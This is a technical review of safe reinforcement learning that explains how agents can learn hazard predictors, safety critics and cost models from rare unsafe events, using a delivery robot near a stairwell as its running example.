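# Learning to predict hazards from rare unsafe events

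## Costs, constraints and the difficulty of rare events

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step served its task. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state, to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do this without collisions, falls or other harm. Most researchers address this requirement with a hand-designed cost, a function that marks certain steps as unsafe, such as every step on which a robot comes within half a metre of a wall.

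In another line of work, the agent learns from the few unsafe events on record to predict which states and actions lead to more of them. It estimates how far to trust each prediction and uses a learned model of its environment to search for accidents that have not happened yet. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe agents, it illustrated the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

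The running example from here on is a delivery robot that carries parcels around an office building with an open stairwell. It falls down the stairs about once in 10,000 trips.

### Reward, cost and budget

At step $t$ the robot is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected return,

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

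The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over the trips that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a parcel that arrives in 100 steps is worth about 37% of one that arrives immediately.

A constrained Markov decision process attaches a second number to each step, the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. It sums the costs in the same way into $J_c(\pi)$ and caps the total:

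$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

The cap $d$ is the cost budget, and a person chooses it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued for making this the standard way to state safety requirements. They objected to the simpler option of subtracting a penalty $\lambda c$ from the reward and training as usual, because nobody can work out the right $\lambda$ from the desired level of safety before running the training. If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark built on a first-person video game, penalty factors of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 led to widely different mixes of reward and cost, and finding a good factor took slow manual trial and error. Many constrained methods therefore adjust $\lambda$ during training,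 raising it while the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is below the budget.

Discounting is awkward when applied to harm because, at $\gamma=0.99$, a fall 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% as much as a fall now.

### A budget is not a ban

A budget allows some violations. That suits wear and tear, or a robot that must finish its round before the battery runs out. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give the robot as an example of a soft constraint. They do not think a budget suits collisions with people, none of which are acceptable. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks constraints by strength. A hard constraint holds at every step, and a probabilistic one holds with at least a stated probability. A cap on expected total cost belongs to the weakest level, which only encourages safety.

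The usual cost budgets are large. Wagner and colleagues cite a threshold of 25 for *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use the same number in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark of the same type, where a policy is called safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. These costs mostly count steps inside a danger zone, and a few such steps may do no harm. But a budget of 25 would not constrain the delivery robot if only falls carried a cost. A fall ends the trip, so the total cost of a trip could never exceed 1, and a robot that fell on every trip would be well within budget.

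Forbidding violations altogether means requiring

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } c(s_t,a_t)>0\big]=0.$$

Costs cannot be negative, so a policy whose expected total cost is zero meets this requirement, and Wagner and colleagues use that fact to reuse ordinary constrained methods with $d=0$. A cap on the probability that anything goes wrong during a trip falls between the ban and the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 on the undiscounted count therefore keeps the chance of a violation at or below 1%. With a budget of 25, the inequality gives no useful limit, because a probability is never above 1.

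Two robots can have the same expected cost but break a rule at very different rates. Suppose each step inside a forbidden zone has a cost of 1. One robot spends a single step in the zone on every trip, while another stays clear on 99 trips and spends 100 steps inside on the hundredth. Both have an expected cost of 1 per trip, but the first breaks the rule on every trip and the second on 1% of trips. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that must keep the probability of a collision below a limit, and notes that an expected-cost constraint with a well-chosen cost can imply this requirement but is not equivalent to it.

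When the constraint applies also matters. Wagner and colleagues require only the final policy to be safe, because they assume that training takes place in simulation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy used in each training episode to stay within the budget. A robot that learns in the actual building needs a constraint that applies throughout training.

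### What people write by hand, and where it fails

The costs themselves are usually short formulas. Tomilin and colleagues use five kinds. A hazard cost is 1 when the robot hits a solid obstacle, or else grows with how far it intrudes into a danger area. A speed cost is 1 above a limit, a height cost grows as the body rises above a ceiling, a contact cost is 1 when a restricted limb touches the ground, and a boundary cost is 1 outside the permitted region. A typical distance rule, from *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), comes to

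$$c=1 \ \text{ if } \ \min_i \lVert x-X_i\rVert \le d_{\text{safe}},\quad\text{otherwise } 0,$$

where $x$ is the position that the robot reaches and the $X_i$ are the obstacles. The speed rule in *Safety-Gymnasium* compares $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$ with a limit $v_{\text{limit}}$.

Engineers would rarely give a robot a cost of 1 only for falling down the stairs, because that cost is zero on nearly every step and leaves the learning algorithm almost nothing to compare. If the robot instead incurs a cost whenever it comes within half a metre of the stairwell, many ordinary trips produce a cost, and the agent can learn which actions lower it. A cost that rises towards the edge works better still, because it also distinguishes near misses by how close they came. *COP-Q* (2026), which presents a robot-control algorithm with separate estimates for safety and reward, reports that when the safety signal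 became binary and sparse, the method lost its advantage over a simpler baseline and training became unstable on two of the simulated robots. The cause was partly specific to that algorithm, which relies on the spread among several estimates and had little spread left to use, so the result is only a warning that other algorithms might have similar trouble.

Dense costs bring their own errors, most obviously when the designer leaves out a hazard. One of the standard Safety Gym tasks contains a vase that the robot can knock over without any cost. The designers did that on purpose, but an agent would treat the vase the same way if they had forgotten to add a cost. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the worry that hand-written specifications will fail to penalise some unsafe behaviour, and reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can be learned from human data.

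Thresholds can also be set at the wrong level. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the speed limit for several simulated walkers is half the top speed that the same body reached after 10 million steps of ordinary training. This rule makes the test reproducible, but it isn't based on the speed at which the body loses its footing, so a real limit set this way could be far too strict or far too lax.

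Some costs also depend on things the agent cannot see. A simulator computes a distance cost from exact positions, while the robot may have only a camera. If the danger near the stairs depends on whether the floor is wet and no sensor registers water, two situations with different costs look identical to the agent, and training cannot teach it to tell them apart. The closest measurements come from Tomilin and colleagues, who trained agents on small camera images instead of position and distance readings. Rewards fell and the agents had more trouble keeping within the cost budget, especially when the camera watched from outside the robot. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even one that ignored costs, so part of the difficulty was in perception itself.

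### One fall in 10,000 trips

Suppose the building's engineers stop writing rules and instead train a hazard predictor on a record of 10,000 trips, one of which ended in a fall. A hazard predictor is a learned function that estimates whether a state or action is unsafe or will lead to an unsafe event. A predictor that outputs "safe" for every trip is 99.99% accurate, but it is useless because it misses the only fall. This failure shows up in its recall, the share of real unsafe events that it flags, which is zero. The imbalance is greater when counted by steps, because at 500 steps a trip the record holds five million steps and still only one fall.

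A clean record also proves less than people tend to think. Let $p$ be the chance of a fall on any one trip, and treat the trips as independent. The chance of $n$ trips without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that remains compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)\approx-3$, and because $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$ when $p$ is small, $p\approx3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trips, the engineers can claim only that the robot falls on fewer than about 1% of trips, which is a hundred times the true rate. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trips.

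If this robot really falls once in 10,000 trips, its chance of completing 30,000 without a fall is about 5%. A robot would need a true rate of about one fall in 43,000 trips to have even odds of passing the test. The 30,000-trip count also assumes that all the trips are alike, so the engineers cannot simply carry the old trips over after changing the route or retraining the policy.

### Why the record is hard to learn from

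The most obvious difficulty is the shortage of positive examples. Collecting thirty falls would take about 300,000 trips and many robots. With only two or three falls, a learner can learn a coincidence, such as every fall happening in the late afternoon, and nothing in the data will contradict it. The shortage can be even more severe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a fixed record that contains no unsafe steps, or at most 100 in a separate small set.

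Even when a fall is recorded, the record doesn't show which step caused it. If a robot went over the edge at step 412, the mistake may have been a turn taken too fast at step 395 or the choice of corridor at step 200. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses records in which an expert labels each whole trajectory 1 if it contains an unsafe transition and 0 if not. The method divides that value among the steps so that the total stays the same, which gives a learning algorithm an easier target. However, many ways of dividing it have the same total, and only some of them put the weight where the error was.

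Other hazards never appear in the record. A two-action example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows the problem. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is zero. With the true cost, any penalty factor $\lambda$ above 1 makes the safe action the better choice, since the unsafe action scores $1-\lambda<0$. If the unsafe event is missing from the data, the learned cost $\hat c$ is 0 for both actions. The unsafe action then scores $1-\lambda\cdot 0=1$ and the safe action scores $0-\lambda\cdot 0=0$, so the unsafe action wins at every $\lambda$. Real violations keep raising $\lambda$ without limit, but this has no effect because $\lambda$ is multiplied by a learned cost of 0. Vignola and colleagues go further and call safe exploration ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can be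 certified safe if the environment might do anything. Some knowledge has to come from outside the record, whether from a simulator, earlier data or a person.

Finally, the agent's own learning changes which hazards it meets. Once the robot learns to avoid the stairwell, it may start cutting through the loading bay, which the old record doesn't cover. It also stops collecting data about the stairs, so its predictions there rely on increasingly old data. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes the underlying conflict between learning an accurate model of the environment, which requires visiting states that may be unsafe, and avoiding every violation, which requires knowing the dangers beforehand. High recall on last month's trips is therefore weak evidence that the robot will predict the hazards it meets now. As the two-action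 example suggests, the relevant measure is recall on the states that the current policy visits.

### Too late to brake

The half-metre ring also excludes some states in which a fall is already unavoidable. Suppose the robot is on a wet floor, one metre from the top step and moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, with enough grip to slow by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a=1.5^2/2\approx1.1$ metres, which is more than the distance to the step. If it has no room to steer clear, it will fall whatever it does next, but its cost is 0 because it has touched nothing and is outside the ring.

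A state like this is infeasible: it is not yet unsafe, but no action can prevent an unsafe event. Xue and colleagues give the definition in terms of a function $h$ that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. The value

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_t\, h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

is the worst moment on the path ahead under the policy that does most to soften it. If $h(s)\le0$ but $V_h^*(s)>0$, the state looks safe and is already lost. Careful data collection makes such states hard to notice. When a supervisor stops a robot just before a collision, the record ends in a state that carries the label "safe", although momentum would have finished the job a moment later.

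To recognise an infeasible state without letting the robot fall, the agent has to look ahead. It needs a world model, a learned function that predicts the next state, or a compressed version of it, from the current state and action. The agent can feed each prediction back into the model to produce an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted steps, without moving the robot. One metre from the stairs, it can simulate braking, swerving and reversing and find that each path ends on the stairs. The model's errors build up from step to step, so a long imagined path is less reliable than a short one.

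Methods that learn hazards from rare events combine these parts in sequence, though few use all of them. Once an event, here the fall, is recorded, a person or a simple detector labels a step or a whole trip, and a hazard predictor learns from the labels. An uncertainty estimate then indicates how far to trust each prediction, ideally separating uncertainty that more data would reduce from randomness that would remain. The world model predicts the states that candidate actions lead to, and the hazard predictor scores those states. Finally, the agent restricts its actions by rejecting or replacing any whose predicted hazard, with a margin for uncertainty, is too high. People still decide what counts as a fall and how wide to make that margin. The robot goes down the stairs if the margin is too narrow, but too wide a margin makes it stop at every doorway and deliver nothing.

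## Training a hazard predictor from few unsafe examples

The simplest hazard predictor is a classifier that takes a state $s$ and outputs a number $q(s)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the state is unsafe. To train it, the engineers label each recorded state $y=1$ if it was unsafe and $y=0$ if not, then adjust the classifier to minimise the cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_i\Big[y_i\ln q(s_i)+(1-y_i)\ln\big(1-q(s_i)\big)\Big].$$

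An output near 0 on an unsafe state adds a lot to this sum, as does an output near 1 on a safe state.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is unsafe. Most classifiers compute a score and convert it to an output $q$ between 0 and 1. In training, each example pushes the score up or down in proportion to $y-q$, where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. If every output starts at 0.5, the 999 safe states each push down with a strength of 0.5, while the unsafe state pushes up with the same strength. The pushes cancel when $q=0.001$, because $999\times0.001=1\times0.999$. Until the classifier learns a feature that distinguishes the unsafe state, it outputs 0.001 for every state, so a cut-off of 0.5 labels them all safe. Learning such a feature would also reduce the average loss very little, since it is already about 0.008 per state, compared with 0.69 for the same uninformed classifier on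 evenly split data.

### Making rare examples count

Engineers usually start with a class weight, multiplying the loss on each unsafe state by a factor $w$. If there are 999 safe states for each unsafe one, $w=999$ gives the two classes equal total weight. A balanced replay buffer has a similar effect. It stores safe and unsafe states separately and draws each training batch from both in a chosen ratio. Engineers can also train an ensemble of classifiers, each on all the unsafe states and a different subset of the safe ones, and average their outputs. This keeps the training sets balanced without discarding most of the safe data.

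Liu, Zhou and colleagues used an early cost predictor of this kind in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020). They expected a single neural network to be biased towards predicting "safe", so they used an ensemble of 400 boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. They also kept safe and unsafe data in separate buffers so that they could cap the ratio between them.

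A planner called the robust cross-entropy method used the cost model. It samples many short action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and discards those with a predicted violation. It then samples more sequences close to the best of those that remain. On the easiest Safety Gym task, the robot committed 16 violations in its first 10,000 training steps, compared with 184 and 169 for two planners that subtracted a penalty from the reward. All three planners used the same cost model, so the difference is evidence for the planner, not the cost model. Liu and colleagues did not compare their trees with a plain network, or two buffers with one, so their results don't show how much either choice helped.

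None of these remedies adds information. If each recorded fall is given a weight of 999, any coincidental feature the few falls share also counts 999 times as much.

### What an alarm is worth

Take 100,000 states, 100 of them unsafe, and a classifier with 90% recall that also raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe states. It flags 90 unsafe states and 999 safe ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is

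$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx8.3\%,$$

so about eleven alarms in twelve are false. Its accuracy is 98.99%, slightly below the 99.9% of a classifier that never raises an alarm. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Recall matters because every unsafe state the predictor misses may end in a fall. How much precision matters depends on what an alarm does. On a trip of 500 steps, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms. That rate is acceptable if each alarm only slows the delivery robot for a second, but the predictor is not worth using if each one stops the robot until a person comes to check.

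Small test sets make recall hard to measure. A classifier that catches nine of ten held-out unsafe states has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The third property is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the states to which it gives a 10% chance of being unsafe, about 10% are. An agent that must keep the chance of a fall below 1% needs calibration because it compares the predicted chance with that limit, while an agent that only ranks its options doesn't need calibration.

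Reweighting spoils calibration. For a state whose true chance of being unsafe is $p$, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds, so with $w=999$, a true chance of 0.1% becomes an output of 50%, and 1% becomes 91%. A buffer that raises the share of unsafe examples by the same factor causes the same distortion. The order of the states doesn't change, so for an engineer who wants only a yes-or-no alarm, the weight is equivalent to a lower cut-off. Anyone who needs a probability has to undo the weight with $p=q/\big(q+w(1-q)\big)$, which turns an output of 99% back into 9%. With a capped buffer, the effective $w$ changes with the mix of collected data, so the correction needs updating.

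### Safety critics

Even a perfect cost predictor would miss an infeasible state, such as the robot's slide towards the stairs. Liu and colleagues themselves named risk over longer horizons as the next thing to add. A safety critic adds it without a world model. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one from a binary label $\mathcal I(s)$, equal to 1 if the state is unsafe, using the equation

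$$Q(s,a)=\mathcal I(s)+\big(1-\mathcal I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. If the robot has already fallen, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the discounted value of whatever comes next. For each recorded step, training computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the critic and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the result.

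A single fall thus affects the estimates for many earlier steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a certain fall, the value is 0.9 one step before, 0.35 ten steps before and 0.12 twenty steps before. Because of this discount, the output is not quite a probability. An agent that rejects actions with values above 0.2 would accept one that leads to a certain fall twenty steps later. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 removes the discount, but then a critic that outputs 1 everywhere satisfies the equation in a task with no safe ending.

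Old data from clumsy early policies can make safe actions look dangerous. A careful turn near the stairs looks deadly if a clumsy policy then drove off the edge. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on data from policies it already constrained, so that careful actions were followed by more careful actions. They also picked actions just under the rejection threshold, where the critic had the most to learn.

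The agent was first free to fail in a practice environment and then learned a harder task with the critic in place. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of attempts, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. With the rejection threshold at 0.05, the agent took the long way round, and raising it to 0.2 made the agent accept the risk of crossing the bridge. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often than hands trained with any rival method, but did the task less well than the unconstrained agent.

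Their safety proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover everything the agent meets later, and that every safe state has an action leading to another safe state. The last assumption fails in infeasible states, at the latest on the final step before the fall.

### Overestimating on purpose

A policy that maximises reward subject to a limit on $Q$ will drift towards actions whose danger the critic underestimates, because those look both rewarding and permitted. Errors in the other direction correct themselves less often, but they only make the robot timid. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore biased the critic upwards. To the usual squared error they added the term

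$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $D$ is the record, $\pi$ the current policy and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. Minimising it raises the estimate for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the record. Where the policy acts as the record did, the two parts cancel. Where the policy proposes something new, the estimate goes up. The term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method that *lowers* estimates of reward for unfamiliar actions, with the sign reversed.

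Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and keeps only those with $Q(s,a)\le\epsilon$. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The limit tightens after failures, since

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V\big),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate per episode and $\hat V$ is the rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.03$ and no recent failures, $\epsilon$ is 0.0003. If $\hat V$ rises above $\chi$, the limit turns negative, no action can pass, and the agent falls back on the least dangerous-looking option every time.

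On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches. A critic based on ensemble disagreement also reached almost no failures, but took longer. Setting $\chi=0$ did not eliminate failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attributed this mainly to the critic's large errors early in training, and accepted that an agent learning only from its own binary failure signal has to fail a few times.

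*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) checked the conservative rule against known answers for a double integrator, a point that can only speed up or slow down along a line. This is similar to the robot's braking problem at the stairs. The rule overestimated failure, as intended. The overestimate appeared to vary with how steeply the true safety value changed from state to state, so an engineer can't correct it by subtracting a fixed margin.

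### Contrastive risk prediction

A fall is easy to recognise, but nobody can confirm that a given state and action would *never* lead to one. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoided safe labels altogether. Their classifier $F$ distinguishes state-action pairs that led to an unsafe state from pairs drawn at random from everything the agent has done, safe or not. Write $r$ for the chance that a pair leads to an unsafe state. If training mixes the two groups in their natural proportions, the ideal output is

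$$F=\frac{r}{r+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{F}{1-F}.$$

A pair that always ends in disaster is equally common in both groups, so it gets $F=0.5$. Zhang and Guo therefore cap the output at 0.5, which keeps $r$ between 0 and 1. The natural proportions matter as much here as they did for the classifier. If unsafe pairs make up half of each training batch, the formula returns $r$ divided by the overall rate of unsafe pairs. When that rate is 1 in 1,000, the result is a thousand times too large before the cap.

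The agent subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from its reward and ends an episode early if the risk exceeds 0.9. To decide how large the multiple must be, Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises linearly along any trajectory that ends in a violation. The agent would then stop at step 450 of a 500-step trip that starts at zero risk. Real hazards can be more sudden, and the robot's risk may jump within a few steps when it turns onto the wet floor. Their algorithm also stores only the final pair before each violation as an unsafe example, so it can warn of danger further ahead only where earlier states resemble that last one.

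In tests on four simulated robots, with three runs each, the method performed about as well as a competing method that learned a model of the environment, and clearly better than two that did not. On two of the robots, it did slightly worse than the model-based method and needed more unsafe examples before it performed well.

### What later work changed

These methods date from 2020 to 2022. Researchers still use learned critics, but have since changed the equation, the safeguards around the critic and the form of its output. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) argues that an only approximately safe set of states isn't safe, and replaces the graded estimate with a yes-or-no one. The evidence so far is a preliminary test in a simple set-up, where its critic outperformed a well-known one.

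In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) put a critic inside a shield, a safety filter that adjusts the policy's choices before the agent acts. Each state includes a limit on the cost the agent may still incur, and the critic estimates the lowest future cost possible after each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the limit on average, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost just often enough to bring the average back within it. They prove a bound on expected cost during training that depends only on the critic's accuracy. They define that accuracy by the critic's largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to establish from a handful of accidents.

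### Counting the steps to an unsafe event

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) changes both what the predictor outputs and how the agent uses it. The paper addresses agents that stop exploring after heavy early penalties. In a small grid world surrounded by water, an ordinary agent learned to move between two or three squares near the start, so it avoided the water but never reached the goal. When its input also included the true distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal. The rest of the paper replaces that true distance with a learned one.

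The labels come from the record at the end of each episode. If the episode contains an unsafe event, each state before the event is labeled with the number of actions the agent took between that state and the event. If the delivery robot fell at step 412, step 411 gets the label 1 and step 395 gets 17. In an episode without an unsafe event, every state gets the largest label, $H_s$, which means that no unsafe event occurred within the horizon. This rule requires the step at which the event occurred, so it doesn't work on data labeled only by episode.

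A network called the steps-to-cost model then learns to predict the label. It outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, $S_1(s),\dots,S_{H_s}(s)$, and training minimises

$$-\ln S_{\delta}(s),$$

where $\delta$ is the state's label. This is cross-entropy again, with many classes instead of two. Mani and colleagues group the steps into bins of four and use a horizon of 80 steps for the Safety Gym tasks and 40 elsewhere, which gives 20 or 10 outputs. They keep the horizon short because near-term danger matters most for the next action and because a long list of outputs is harder to use. On a driving task, finer bins helped, while the benefit of a longer horizon levelled off at about 50 steps.

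The distribution can distinguish between states that have the same average label. Suppose half the robot's past visits to the wet floor ended in a fall four steps later, and the other half passed without trouble through the 80-step horizon. The average label is 42, which describes neither case and is the same as for a state that reliably precedes a fall by 42 steps. The distribution for the wet floor has peaks at 4 and 80, so a policy can treat the two states differently.

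The policy then receives the model's output as additional input. If the robot's state is a list of positions and speeds, the 20 probabilities are appended to that list. If the input is camera images, they are appended to the features that the network has extracted. The model does not block any actions. The agent still learns from rewards and costs in the usual way, but it no longer has to infer from penalties alone how close it is to danger.

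This difference also affects which data suit the model. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded data from reckless policies because it would make the critic too pessimistic, causing it to reject good actions. Mani and colleagues mixed data from many recent policies and discarded only the oldest. Their model helped less when they trained it on data from the current policy alone. It did not help at all when they replaced the distribution with a single expected chance of failure, presumably because the underlying algorithm already estimated that chance.

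They added the model to several existing algorithms and ran each combination with five random seeds. The table gives the averages for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits each policy update so that the estimated amount of unsafe behaviour stays within a set limit. The tasks are turning a pen in a simulated hand without dropping it, driving a car in traffic, and two Safety Gym tasks in which a robot moves to a goal or presses buttons.

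| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with steps-to-cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pen | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Driving | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Driving | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
| Goal | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Goal | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| Buttons | Cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Buttons | Return | 0.91 | 2.21 |

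Drops fell by 28% and driving costs by 26%, but the cost rate on the two Safety Gym tasks fell by about 7%. Task performance improved more, though results varied widely between runs, and the 47% success rate has a spread of 34 percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper lists the change from 1.61 to 1.49 as a 19.67% reduction, although those averages give 7.5%. With camera images, return on the goal task rose from 2.54 to 8.13 and the cost rate fell from 2.0 to 1.7.

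Even the improved agent dropped the pen 4,797 times, so the model had thousands of unsafe events to learn from. Mani and colleagues allowed the agent to drop the pen in up to a tenth of episodes, because it learned nothing about the task when the limit was zero. Their results are good evidence that the representation helps when failures are common, but much weaker evidence that it would help a robot that falls once in 10,000 trips. One fall supplies about 80 informative labels where a plain classifier gets one, but all 80 describe the same approach to the same stairs.

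As Mani and colleagues acknowledge, the horizon also means that a state at the start of a long one-way track towards a hazard gets a "safe" label, because the hazard is too many steps away. If the delivery robot's real mistake was its choice of corridor at step 200, an 80-step model will miss it because the fall comes 212 steps later, at step 412.

### When every fall happened on the same stairs

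Suppose all the recorded falls happened at the east stairwell, and the building also has a loading bay with an open edge. The robot has crossed the bay a few hundred times without falling. Every predictor described so far would probably rate the bay as safe, for somewhat different reasons.

Each crossing of the bay gives the weighted classifier only safe labels, and a larger weight only makes the stairwell examples count for more. A safety critic also lacks evidence of danger in the bay, because it passes estimates of danger backwards along recorded steps and no recorded path leads from the bay to a fall. The conservative term raises estimates for unfamiliar actions, but only in recorded states. It should raise the estimate for a sharper turn in the bay. However, if the robot repeats its usual crossing when the floor is icy and no sensor detects the ice, the two parts of the term cancel and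 the estimate stays low.

The contrastive classifier's training data includes the bay among the random pairs but never among the unsafe ones, so its predicted risk there tends towards zero. Neither group contains examples from parts of the building that the robot has never entered, so the output there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The steps-to-cost model is trained with the full horizon as the label for every uneventful crossing, so it gives the policy a confident prediction that nothing unsafe will happen for 80 steps.

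Mani and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained the steps-to-cost model on the button task, froze it and used it on the goal task, where the hazards have a different distribution. The agent learned faster than it did without the model, but ended up performing worse than an agent whose model had trained on the goal task from the start. Letting the transferred model keep learning eliminated this difference. Some knowledge of hazards therefore carried over, but both tasks contain the same kind of danger zone, and the robot could enter many of them while it adjusted.

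How well the predictor generalizes depends heavily on its input. If the robot's state gives its position on the floor plan, a classifier can learn that falls happen at the east end of the second floor, which doesn't help it predict falls in the bay. If the state instead gives the distance to the nearest drop, the same few falls may be enough for the predictor to flag any open edge as dangerous. A person usually chooses this input, and that choice can matter more than the one between a classifier and a critic. Without such an input, the engineers need unsafe examples from the bay itself, perhaps taken from a weaker agent's failures.

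## Finding the hazardous step when only an episode is labelled

Most of the predictors described so far learn from records that show which step was unsafe, but people often provide less detail. A supervisor may press a stop button when the robot gets into trouble, or watch a recording of a trip and mark the whole trip unsafe. If a 500-step trip has only one mark, the learner has to work out which steps were unsafe. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

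Suppose the delivery robot fell at step 412 because it turned too fast at step 395. To prevent another fall, the agent has to learn that the turn was hazardous, either directly from the labels or with a safety critic.

### Giving every step its segment's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches a whole episode, then labels it in segments of equal length, marking a segment unsafe if the agent entered an unsafe state at any point. This rule should give more consistent labels than asking the evaluator how bad each segment was.

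Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated chance that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so the natural estimate for a whole segment is

$$p(\text{segment})=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

This product is hard to fit to the labels when segments are long. If every step has a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 500 steps is only 0.7%, and if the chance is 50%, the product is about $10^{-151}$. In a test with episode-length segments, the training signal either exploded or vanished. RLSF therefore changes the term for unsafe segments from $1-\prod_t p$, the chance that at least one step was unsafe, to $\prod_t(1-p)$, the chance that every step was. The new term usually describes an unsafe segment wrongly, but its logarithm splits into a separate term for each step. Each step then gets its segment's label, and the learner trains an ordinary classifier on partly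 wrong labels.

The labels are wrong in only one direction. An unsafe step always has the label "unsafe", while a safe step has that label only when it shares a segment with an unsafe one. If a step appears $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, the classifier's ideal output is

$$p=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

The step gets a cost of 1 if $p$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

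Imagine a clumsier robot that falls on 20 of 100 trips, with one label for each trip.

| What the robot did | Safe trips | Unsafe trips | $p$ | Learned cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crossed the lobby | 76 | 19 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Waited on the landing | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Went over the top step | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Waiting on the landing is harmless, but the robot rarely waits there except when it is about to reach the stairs, so the wait gets a cost. Shorter segments can correct this. If the evaluator labels 50 steps at a time, and the wait shares a segment with the fall on only four trips, the counts become 16 safe and 4 unsafe. The estimate rises to 0.80 and the cost disappears. Only labelling every step separately is guaranteed to eliminate such errors.

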